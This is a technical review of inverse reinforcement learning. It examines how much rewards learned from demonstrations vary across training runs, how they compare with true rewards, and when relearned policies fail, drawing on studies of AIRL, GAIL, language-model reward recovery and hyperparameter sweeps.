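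Individual results from the same study suggest that averaging across participants hides much of the difference between seeds. Kim and colleagues used the policies, rather than the reward, to estimate how much each participant's planning depth shifts near a vehicle. Between seeds, the rank correlation of this estimate across participants was only 0.53 on the crossing task and 0.20 on the highway, although the average imitation scores were almost identical.

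### What the correlations may over- or understate

The study probably makes the runs look more alike than they are, because it compares rewards only in states that the participants visited. It includes actions they did not take in those states, but not situations they avoided, where the data constrain the rewards least. On states from the held-out crossing maps, the mean correlation was slightly lower, at 0.837 for standard AIRL and 0.772 for SC-AIRL, but those states still come from the same person doing the same task.

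The correlation also reflects average differences between actions. If two runs both assign higher rewards to moving forward on average, this raises their correlation, even if they differ in which situations they reward it.

Besides the learned reward, the generator received a fixed reward from the environment at the end of an episode, such as a bonus for a fast crossing or a penalty for a collision. This fixed reward was the same in every run, which probably made the generators more similar than the learned reward alone would have. The reward network was also very small, with a hidden layer of eight units. Larger networks can represent more functions that fit the same data, so their rewards might vary more between runs.

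Shaping could have the opposite effect, because Kim and colleagues compared the raw rewards without canonicalizing them. If two standard AIRL runs divide the discriminator's score differently between g and the shaping term, their rewards can differ harmlessly. The shaping term can be large. In one set of crossing runs, its variance was typically 41% of the whole score's variance. But the effect may be modest, since the two highway runs without a shaping term correlated at 0.854, only a little above standard AIRL's 0.833.

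The study has no ground-truth reward, because nobody knows what the participants were pursuing. Kim and colleagues treat each learned reward as a description of one person's values in one environment. Their correlations measure how consistent the runs are, but all the runs could share the same errors. The researchers also kept most hyperparameters fixed, including learning rates and the size of the reward network, so the figures cover only a small part of the variation that different research teams would introduce.

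### Other comparisons of learned rewards

No other study in robotics, behaviour modelling or language-model research appears to report pairwise distances between deep IRL rewards learned from the same demonstrations, though a few come close.

*Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares two rewards learned from airline flight records. The original run used flights that followed standard procedures as expert demonstrations, and the repeat used flights with the smoothest recorded motion. Only 6.2% of flights met both criteria. The rewards correlated at 0.99, much closer agreement than in the road tasks even though the demonstrations differed. However, the reward covered just 27 discrete states, and a table that small allows little of the random variation seen in a deep network. The result is therefore evidence about the choice of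 experts, not about seeds.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports correlations between the reward maps that several methods inferred for mice in a labyrinth. The maps were broadly similar, but the comparison doesn't vary the seed within a method, and the methods did not all receive the data in the same form.

Researchers working on language models mention non-identifiability more often than they measure it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward to train small language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. They ran the recovery for 60 epochs and counted the result of each epoch as a distinct reward model. Eight of these classified toxic sentences about equally well but assigned rewards of different sizes, with some mainly penalizing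 toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones.

However, successive epochs of one training process are not independent runs, and Joselowitz and colleagues give no correlations between the models. Some of the differences may also be trivial, because adding a constant to a reward can shift it from mostly penalizing toxic text to mostly favouring harmless text without changing which of two outputs ranks higher.

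Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, worked on the same problem with 20,000 pairs of outputs, with one output in each pair marked as preferred. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that this reduces variance across seeds, but their table does not support that claim for the reward itself. The margins on the STARC distance to the true reward are ±0.007 to ±0.037 for the four versions of their method, compared with ±0.002 and ±0.003 for the two standard methods.

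Even a small margin would be little evidence of agreement between runs, since rewards at the same distance from the truth can still be far from each other. Patel and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that extra constraints cannot increase the variance across seeds, because they shrink the set of admissible rewards. This shows only that the greatest distance between two admissible rewards cannot grow. The variance can still be larger in a smaller set, because it depends on where in the set the training runs end up.

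*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead estimates a probability distribution over rewards for language models. The width of that distribution reflects uncertainty about the reward under the statistical model's assumptions. It does not measure how much rewards differ between ordinary training runs.

### Why most papers report policy scores

Repeated runs are common in robotics, but researchers use them to answer other questions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives average returns over nine seeds, but each seed trains a new policy on the same reward rather than learning a new reward. Wulfe and colleagues learned each reward five times, but they collected new data each time and averaged the distances to the true reward. *IQ-Learn* (2021) and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) also contain comparisons with a known reward. When a benchmark provides the true reward,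 measuring the distance between two learned rewards can seem unnecessary.

Policy scores also allow comparison with methods such as GAIL and behavioural cloning, which do not produce a usable reward, and they come in units readers know, such as return or success rate. Distances between rewards have no agreed metric or coverage distribution. Joselowitz and colleagues, for instance, evaluated the toxicity of their retrained language models over 15 seeds, but showed how rewards vary only through examples from one training process.

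*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) starts from 30 random initializations and reports the accuracy of only the reward with the highest likelihood at the time. This is a sensible way to get a good fit, but it discards the other 29 rewards, which would have shown how much the rewards varied.

Studies do few runs because training takes a lot of computation. SC-AIRL, for example, took up to 75 hours per participant on the crossing task. Comparing the rewards from existing runs takes little computation, so this doesn't explain why so few papers do it. Many published studies with three or five seeds could have correlated their saved reward networks on a common set of transitions.

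## How close do the runs come to the true reward?

Results differ widely across benchmarks with a known reward. In a maze experiment from 2020, two AIRL rewards correlated with the true reward at about 0.35 and −0.20, while some methods from 2026 reach 0.8 or 0.9. Most of these figures are averages over runs or come from one selected run, so they show little of the variation between runs.

### The PointMaze experiment

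The maze experiment comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. In PointMaze, a simulated point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers trained nine policies on the true reward and used the best one as the expert. Its 100,000 time steps of demonstrations gave AIRL plenty of data. The researchers then ran AIRL for a million steps with two types of reward, one that depends only on the state and one that also depends on the action.

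For comparison, the researchers learned two more rewards from much more direct information. They learned one by fitting a network to the true reward's values (regression) and the other from comparisons between five-step trajectories, labelled according to the true reward (preference learning). They also trained new policies from scratch on every frozen reward, using nine seeds for each.

| Reward | EPIC distance from truth | Correlation | Generator's return | Return of new policies |
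|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 1.00 | none | −5.19 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.997 | none | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.991 | none | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.35 | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | −0.20 | −5.05 | −30.7 |

The distances are for transitions from random actions, and the correlations are 1 − 2D², where D is the distance. An unrelated reward would have a distance of 0.71. The state-only reward was somewhat closer to the true reward than that, and the state-action reward was slightly further away. Returns are measured by the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

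Both AIRL generators did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished AIRL rewards did very badly. The paper suggests that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator takes and fail elsewhere. The distances on expert transitions don't fit this explanation well, because a successful generator should take much the same transitions as the expert. Those distances were 0.520 for the state-only reward and 0.930 for the state-action reward, which correspond to correlations of 0.46 and −0.73. The generators may instead have succeeded because they trained on the whole sequence of rewards, the last of which was a poor guide by itself.

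The paper describes EPIC as fairly robust to the choice of coverage distribution, because the distance for each learned reward changed by less than a factor of two. The changes look larger when expressed as correlations. The state-only reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.35 on random transitions and 0.67 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to AIRL. The researchers tuned the settings for regression and preference learning but mostly used defaults for AIRL. They also trained regression for ten times as many steps as AIRL and preference learning for five times as many, both on data from the same kinds of behaviour they later used to measure the distances. Network size probably doesn't explain AIRL's results, since the regression reward also came from a network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

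### What best-of-five reporting hides

The two AIRL rewards in the table are each the best of five seeds. The researchers selected them by ground-truth return because AIRL's results varied so much. They acknowledge that this favours AIRL, and note that it still did worse than the other methods. They also point out that they were testing distance measures, not reward-learning algorithms. That is a reasonable defence of their conclusions, but because the table includes only the best seeds, it shows almost nothing about how much AIRL rewards vary.

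The published confidence intervals can easily be misread because they don't include any variation from running AIRL again. For the state-only reward, the 95% interval for the EPIC distance is 0.570 to 0.574. It comes from 30 seeds, which only change which transitions are sampled to estimate the distance. The intervals for the new policies' returns come from nine seeds, which vary only the policy training. The paper doesn't give distances for the other four runs.

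Reporting only the best of five runs can hide both how well a typical run does and how much runs vary. If runs are independent, someone who trains the method once has only a one in six chance of beating the best of five earlier runs. If the scores are also normally distributed, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of single runs. Repeating the whole procedure would still understate the spread, because the standard deviation of the best of five is only about two thirds that of single runs.

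Picking the best of five runs has the strongest effect on methods that sometimes fail completely. If half of all runs fail, all five will fail only 1 time in 32, so the reported run will be a success about 97% of the time. Selection can also make a stable method and an unstable one look alike. Suppose one method's rewards correlate with the true reward at 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another's at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If researchers could pick the most accurate reward of five, they would report about 0.62 for both methods.

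In PointMaze, however, the researchers chose runs by their return (presumably the generator's), which may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the reward. Of the two AIRL versions, the one with the better generator had the less accurate reward. If return and accuracy are unrelated across seeds, choosing the run with the best return amounts to choosing a reward at random, and the published distances might be fairly typical. There is still only one distance for each version.

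### Accurate policies with inaccurate rewards

Methods that don't use adversarial training can also produce a good policy alongside a poor reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods from machine learning and economics that choose the reward to make the expert's actions as likely as possible. Apparently, in one case, a method's reward was far from the true reward by EPIC distance, although its policy was similar to those of the other methods.

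This can happen because each method derives its policy from Q(s,a), the immediate reward plus the expected future value. Maximum causal entropy IRL recomputes the optimal future value at every gradient step. The conditional choice probability method saves time by calculating future value under a simple estimate of the expert's policy. Nested pseudo-likelihood starts with the same estimate and refines it repeatedly, converging to the exact solution if the first estimate is close enough.

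If the estimate of the expert's policy is poor, the future values will be wrong. The fitting procedure can still match the expert's actions by adding an opposite error to the reward. The two errors cancel in Q, so the policy looks right and the errors don't lower the likelihood.

### IRL without the loop

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the unstable training loop by learning the reward in three stages, each of which runs once.

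They start with a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After training on the demonstrations, the network gives the direction in which a small change makes an action more likely under the expert's policy. For a maximum-entropy expert, Q also rises fastest in this direction, so they can fit Q to it directly. They then estimate the value V of each state from Q.

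The directions show how Q varies between actions in one state, but not between states. Adding any function b(s) to Q leaves the directions unchanged. The second stage therefore estimates b(s), mainly by keeping the implied rewards small and setting the value of terminal states to zero. The third stage computes the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′) and fits a network to it.

The ambiguity in the second stage is again potential shaping. Adding a function b(s) to both Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is shaping with potential Φ = −b. Chen and colleagues use a rule to pick one member of the equivalence class, which leaves less room for separate runs to produce different ones.

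The table gives the correlations between the rewards from nine methods and the true reward on the same states and actions. The Pearson correlation comes first, followed by the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

| Task | AIRL | Loop-free IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.91 |
| Medium maze | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.82 |
| Large maze | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.87 |
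| Robot arm in a kitchen | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.81 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.81 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Average | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.85 |

The other seven methods had average Pearson correlations between 0.47 and 0.69, so AIRL was near the top of the older methods. Its results are much better than in PointMaze, but the two studies are hard to compare because Chen and colleagues used different tasks and averaged over five runs instead of selecting one. They also correlated the raw rewards, so harmless shaping counts as error.

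In the small maze, AIRL's ranking of individual steps was much more accurate than its reward values. The values still matter because policies are evaluated on total reward. If a learned reward ranks every step correctly but exaggerates small rewards, several mediocre steps can add up to more than one excellent step.

Each correlation is an average over five runs, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. An average of 0.66 could come from five similar runs, or from four at 0.80 and one at 0.10.

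They do give a spread for a related test, which measures how accurately the learned reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs. An offline version of maximum-likelihood IRL, which learns from stored data alone, had an accuracy of 66.0% ± 12.4 on the pen task, where guessing would give 50%. A run one standard deviation below the average would be only slightly better than guessing. On the block-pushing task, the same method scored 42.7% ± 1.2, so its runs were consistently worse than guessing.

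Even without the loop, the results depend on the settings. The first stage requires Q to be higher, by a fixed margin, for the expert's action than for slightly altered actions. With a margin of 1, policies trained on the learned reward solved the small maze 98% of the time. The success rate fell to 57% with a margin of 0.5 and to 61% with a margin of 2.

### States the expert did not visit

An average correlation can also hide large differences between familiar and unfamiliar states. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. It studies many agents who act in the same environment but have different rewards, such as users of a recommender system. For each agent, on-support states are those in the agent's own data, and off-support states appear only in other agents' data.

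Their method assumes that the log-odds of each action are a weighted sum of a small number of functions, which all agents share but weight differently. It fits the functions and weights by predicting all the agents' actions, then converts each function into a reward and combines these rewards using each agent's weights. The method can still estimate a sensible reward for an agent in a state that agent never visited, provided that the agents who did visit it differ enough in what they want.

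With 128 agents and 500 decisions from each, the off-support correlation between the learned reward and the true reward was 0.88 in a driving simulator, 0.78 in a simulated recommender system and 0.53 in a navigation task with four rooms. Fitting each agent separately with the same kind of reward calculation gave 0.74, 0.18 and 0.39. The difference was largest in the recommender system, where users tire of a topic and each user's data cover only some of the states.

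Tran and colleagues also tested whether coverage causes the improvement. In selected states, they deleted data from the agents who contributed most to learning one direction of preference. The error in that direction grew as they deleted more. Deleting the same number of observations without targeting that direction affected that error much less, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

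In this study the plus-or-minus does refer to the accuracy of the learned reward, and the graphs of correlation against sample size show its standard deviation over ten seeds. This is closer to a measure of run-to-run variation than anything in the PointMaze or loop-free results, but the method doesn't use adversarial training. In the experiment with up to 128 agents, the researchers also drew the agents' preferences at random, so differences between seeds may partly reflect different tasks.

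The correlations also depend on the method's assumption that a weighted average of the rewards for the available actions is known in each state. This assumption singles out one reward among all those that fit the policy. Tran and colleagues put the true reward into the same form before comparing. This is a fair way to exclude harmless shaping, but with real people nobody would know whether the assumed averages were right.

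### Recovering the reward behind a language model

The highest correlations come from language models. Developers often fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on human judgements scores their responses. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used five existing reward models as known rewards and tried to recover each from the behaviour of a language model trained on it.

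For each prompt, the reward network sees one response from the fine-tuned model and four from the original model, and learns to identify the fine-tuned model's response. This works because fine-tuning ideally multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/β), up to a normalizing constant, where R is the reward and β controls how far the model can move from the original. The original probabilities and the normalizing constant cancel in the comparison, so the network can learn R without computing either.

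| Known reward model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.01 |
| Ultra-RM | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| RM-Safe | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.01 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.01 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |

The paper's introduction gives a rank correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but in the detailed results only Ultra-RM reaches that figure.

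The problem is also easier than in a maze or on a road. A whole response counts as a single action, so there are no later states and no shaping to confuse with the reward. If the fine-tuned model fits the formula, the data determine the reward except for its scale and a constant for each prompt. Responses from the original model also help by showing what the model would have done without the reward, a baseline that ordinary demonstrations lack.

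New policies trained on the recovered rewards did well, unlike those in PointMaze. GPT-4 preferred their responses to those of the original fine-tuned models 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The new policies started from the same model as the original ones and used the same training settings, with a penalty for moving far from that starting model. They may therefore have had little chance to reach responses on which the recovered reward was badly wrong.

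The plus-or-minus is a 95% confidence interval for the mean over three seeds. If Beigi and colleagues used the standard formula for small samples, an interval of ±0.01 implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.004. The runs were thus almost equally far from the true reward, but two runs that each correlate with it at 0.89 could correlate with each other anywhere from 0.58 to 1.

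## Do the differences matter when a new policy is trained on the reward?

The differences can matter. In several studies, new policies trained on a finished reward did badly, even though the policy trained alongside that reward had matched the expert. It is much less clear to what extent differences between reward runs cause these failures, because training a new policy is also a random process. No study of rewards learned from demonstrations appears to have separated these two sources of variation.

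### Two sources of variance

In the PointMaze experiment's relearning test, researchers froze a learned reward, trained a new policy (the relearner) on it from scratch, and scored that policy by the ground-truth reward.

When someone trains relearners on several rewards, the return of relearner j on reward i is

return = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the effect of the reward run, with variance σ_R², and bᵢⱼ is the effect of the policy run, with variance σ_P². One relearner per reward reveals only the sum σ_R² + σ_P². Many relearners on a single reward reveal only σ_P².

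A nested design separates the two sources of variance by training m new policies on each of k rewards. The variance in return among policies trained on the same reward estimates σ_P². The k average returns, one per reward, have variance σ_R² + σ_P²/m, so subtracting σ_P²/m gives an estimate of σ_R².

For example, let σ_R be 300 points and σ_P 400 points. The scores of single relearners then have a standard deviation of 500 points. With ten rewards and five relearners each, the standard error of the overall average is 110 points, but an analysis that treats the 50 relearners as independent would give 71. Adding relearners per reward helps little, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 95 points. More reward runs are also needed to estimate σ_R. Assuming normal distributions and no policy noise, the 95% interval for σ_R extends from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate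 with three reward runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar split in its theoretical analysis. When a policy for a new environment is trained on stored data, its error comes partly from the estimated reward and partly from the limited data on the new environment's transitions.

### Ten rewards with five relearners each

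In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney and colleagues learned rewards for the simulated HalfCheetah robot from 2,000 comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, and the behaviour came from a policy trained during reward learning. They varied how long this policy trained, up to 8 million steps. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies, called relearners, on each learned reward.

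With the same number of comparisons, longer training improved the original policies but worsened the new policies trained on the learned reward. Nearly all the behaviour compared after 8 million steps was good, while the behaviour compared after 1 million steps was more varied. McKinney and colleagues suggest that after longer training the reward fits good behaviour too closely and is a poor guide for a policy that is just starting to learn.

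Their design could have separated the two variances, but the paper gives only an average and a 90% confidence band for each setting. These results show the effect of training time but not how much the ten rewards differed. The band is also too narrow if it was calculated as though all 50 relearners were independent.

Their gridworld experiment is more informative about differences between reward runs. It has an inside room and an outside room, joined by a small gap, and the true reward favours staying inside. The researchers solved for the best (slightly randomized) policy under each learned reward instead of training relearners. This removes nearly all the policy noise, so the differences across 20 seeds come almost entirely from the reward runs.

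With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original policies, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original policy. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so you could not have predicted the failures from their scores.

The original policies usually stayed inside, so few comparisons covered the outside room and the networks mostly extrapolated the rewards there. If a network happened to give some outside state a higher reward than anything inside, a new policy trained on that reward went there. The ensemble averages five networks trained on resampled data. If their errors were independent, averaging would cut the standard deviation of the error by a factor of about 2.2, which would lower these accidental peaks. Averaging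 cannot remove errors that all five networks share.

These rewards were learned from preferences, so the failure rates do not apply to IRL. The mechanism probably also occurs in IRL, and it may be stronger there because expert demonstrations contain very little bad behaviour, while preference comparisons can include it. AIRL gets its examples of bad behaviour from the generator, which stops producing them as it improves.

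Ensembles also seem promising for IRL. If several runs return scaled and shaped versions of the same reward, their average is also a scaled and shaped version of that reward, so these differences remain harmless after averaging.

### Discriminators that forget bad behaviour

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They used the saved discriminators to score the behaviour of a separate policy at each stage of its training. Early discriminators recognized poor behaviour well, but the final ones gave it higher rewards than good behaviour. Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from old data while training on new data. A new policy trained on the final discriminator's reward would start with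 poor behaviour, which is where that discriminator is least reliable.

The DARL method averages about 100 discriminators saved during training. It also limits how much information about the next state reaches the discriminator, so that the reward depends less on the environment's transitions. On HalfCheetah, averaging alone was enough to train a new policy on the reward in the original environment, but not when gravity changed.

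The members of this ensemble come from successive stages of one training run, whereas McKinney and colleagues trained theirs in parallel. Averaging across these stages should reduce forgetting, but it won't necessarily make the rewards from different seeds more similar.

Luo and colleagues also introduced a measure called reward consistency. They train a relearner and check, for each pair of successive policies, whether the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r agree on which policy is better:

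consistency = share of updates where [J_r̂(π_t) − J_r̂(π_{t+1})] · [J_r(π_t) − J_r(π_{t+1})] > 0

J is a policy's average return under the reward in its subscript. A reward that is right about every update scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. The table gives the results when gravity varied between episodes.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
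| Ant | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.00 | 0.26 ± 0.02 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.00 | 0.63 ± 0.11 |
| Hopper | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.17 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.00 |

Many of the AIRL rewards were little better than guessing, and some were worse than guessing. Yet in the original environment, the generators of state-action AIRL exceeded the expert's return or came within 3% of it on all four robots.

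The ± values are standard errors over at least three seeds. With exactly three seeds, a standard error of 0.17 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29, so AIRL's consistency on Hopper must have varied greatly between runs. But the paper doesn't specify whether a new seed means a new reward, a new relearner or both. The consistency measure also ignores the size of each change, so small random fluctuations late in training count as much as large early improvements.

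### Rewards that do train new policies

Rewards learned from demonstrations can successfully train new policies. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy visits states in the same proportions as the expert. When f-IRL learned rewards from one expert trajectory on each of four robots, new policies trained on those rewards reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return. Policies trained on rewards from maximum-entropy IRL reached 79% to 96%.

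AIRL's relearner scored −3% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah, the only robot where it was tested. This is weak evidence against AIRL's rewards, because the generator had already failed on HalfCheetah, scoring 19%. On the other robots, the generator reached 1% at best, despite extensive tuning.

The paper doesn't report the relearners' spread or how many rewards they trained on. These omissions matter most for maximum-entropy IRL on Ant, where the original policies had a return of 3,179 ± 2,721 over three seeds. One run near zero and two near 4,750 would give almost exactly those figures. The relearners' 79% corresponds to a return of about 4,700, so they may have trained on a reward from a successful run.

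*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it takes the same actions as the expert. The paper tests this method with four demonstrations of a small task in which a point moves to a goal at the centre of a plane. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode. Guided cost learning is an older maximum-entropy method that estimates the reward gradient from sampled trajectories.

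| Method | Original policy | Relearner, same starting points | Relearner, new starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

Guided cost learning had the best original policy, but new policies trained on its reward performed worst. AIRL's reward worked from the original starting points but was unreliable from new ones.

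Szot and colleagues describe the ± values as standard errors over three seeds, but 0.78 cannot be a standard error, because distances are never negative and the standard error of non-negative numbers cannot exceed their average, here 0.53. If 0.78 is instead the standard deviation over the seeds, two new policies at 0.08 and one at 1.43 would fit both figures. In that case, AIRL's reward worked as well as before in two runs and failed in the third, and no run was close to the average.

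A small spread does not imply a good reward either. In a harder task, a robot arm had to reach goals across a much larger region than in the demonstrations. New policies succeeded 76% ± 16 of the time when trained on BC-IRL's reward and 34% ± 1 when trained on AIRL's.

Beigi and colleagues recovered the reward behind a fine-tuned language model and trained a new policy on it. The new policy scored 4.41 on the true reward, compared with 4.55 for the fine-tuned model and 2.15 for the model before fine-tuning, so it achieved about 94% of the improvement. They reported no measure of spread for this comparison.

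### A spread with no clear source

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, report spreads for new policies trained on the learned rewards. Their method groups demonstrations by expert and penalizes the discriminator for relying on features that indicate expert behaviour in some groups but not in others. They compare it with plain AIRL and with AIRL plus a standard penalty that keeps the discriminator smooth. They learned each reward from ten trajectories, then used it to train new policies for a million steps on robots with altered body masses.

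| Robot | Expert | AIRL | AIRL, smoothness penalty | AIRL, causal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 ± 1,716 | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 ± 527 | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 3,120 ± 524 | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 ± 2,020 | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 ± 2,064 | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

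The paper by Ovinnikov and colleagues doesn't support reading 581 ± 1,049 as a measure of how much five AIRL rewards for Ant differed. According to the table's caption, the results are averages over ten rollouts and come from training "the model" with five seeds. Ovinnikov and colleagues don't define the ± or specify whether "the model" is the reward, the relearner or both.

The expert's spread on Ant is 1,716 without any relearning. The same expert figures appear in the tables for three other physical changes, so they probably don't reflect altered robots. Differences between episodes alone can apparently produce a spread this large. AIRL's spread of 1,049 may therefore include episode noise, policy noise and differences between rewards in unknown proportions.

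The averages also depend heavily on which alterations they include. Plain AIRL's relearners on Humanoid scored 4,507 when the researchers altered friction but 357 when they altered the range of the motors. The comparison also favors the penalties, because Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that worked best on each robot. But the gains on Walker2d and Hopper are probably too large for this selection to explain.

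### How the test can mislead

A reward with serious errors can still score well in retraining if the score doesn't measure those errors. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 Arctic voyages by cargo ships and tankers. New policies trained on the AIRL reward reached their destinations in 59.1% ± 1.1 of episodes. With a version of AIRL that also infers a hidden description of each vessel, the figure was 59.2% ± 5.2. But complete routes generated from these rewards were 12 to 14 times the correct length. A simpler linear reward gave the most realistic routes and the worst retraining results.

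The two versions' averages are almost identical, but their spreads differ by a factor of nearly five. With only three seeds, that is weak evidence of a difference in stability. If the results were normally distributed with equal true spreads, a ratio at least this large would occur about 9% of the time.

A reward that trains a good policy in one environment is not guaranteed to do so in another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies rewards learned from two experts who share a reward but act under different transition dynamics. Earlier work gave conditions under which such a reward transfers to new dynamics when both experts' policies are fully known. The paper shows that these conditions don't guarantee transfer when only demonstrations are available.

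The opposite error is to judge a usable reward as bad because policy training failed. This could have happened with AIRL in the point task, where the reward was high only near the demonstrated paths and gave little guidance to policies that started elsewhere. Extending training from the 5 million steps used in the table to 15 million reduced the distance from new starting points from 0.53 to 0.08 ± 0.01, the same as from the original ones. In *GRACE* (2025), where a language model writes the reward as code, some recovered rewards also failed to train a policy because they gave too little guidance along the way. Adding shaping terms made the signal denser.

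Some differences between rewards do not seem to affect relearners. In a second gridworld, McKinney and colleagues found that the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but the relearners did not get noticeably worse.

Researchers also retrain policies least often on the hardest tasks. Chen and colleagues trained new policies for the mazes and the robot kitchen, but for the robot hand and the block-pushing task they only tested whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones.

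Two checks that need little compute would make a failed test easier to interpret. The first is to train a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and training budget, as Luo and colleagues did. If that policy also fails, the algorithm or the budget is inadequate. The second is to score the relearner and the expert with the learned reward. If the relearner scores lower than the expert, policy training did not find the behaviour that the learned reward favours. If it scores higher than the expert but does badly on the true reward, the learned reward is the problem.

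## Which design choices and hyperparameters change the outcome?

Researchers know much more about how settings affect the imitating policy than about how they affect the reward. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, the largest study, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and found that settings can determine whether an agent behaves nearly as well as the expert or fails. But they scored every agent by its return on the true reward, so their results don't measure how the learned reward changes.

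### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues wrote one program that covers GAIL and most of AIRL and has more than 50 adjustable choices. These include four policy optimizers and seven regularizers, which keep the discriminator from fitting the demonstrations too closely. Five of the ten tasks use simulated robots such as Hopper and Humanoid. The others use a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations for eight tasks, and people supplied them for the other two, which are second versions of the door and hammer tasks. The researchers used 11 demonstration trajectories per task and kept only every 20th state-action pair.

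The first sweep varied 57 hyperparameters over 12,083 configurations per task. For each configuration, the program picked every value independently and at random from a list. The researchers then removed clearly bad values and ran a main sweep of 43 hyperparameters, with 25,334 configurations per task. A third sweep of 7,991 configurations per task also varied batch size and how often training reused each transition.

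The study varied all the settings at once because they interact. If the best learning rate depends on the regularizer, comparing regularizers at a single learning rate can rank them incorrectly.

An agent's score is its average return at ten points during training, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. To judge an option, such as a particular optimizer, the researchers took all configurations that used it and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. An average would depend heavily on bad configurations that nobody would use. The 95th percentile corresponds to a modest amount of tuning, since someone who tries 13 random configurations has about an even chance of reaching it (the probability that all 13 score below it is 0.95¹³, or 51%).

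Each configuration ran only once per task, so the sweeps cannot show whether a high score came from good settings or a lucky seed.

### How much the scores vary

The table gives scores at the end of training in the third sweep.

| Task | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Ant | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
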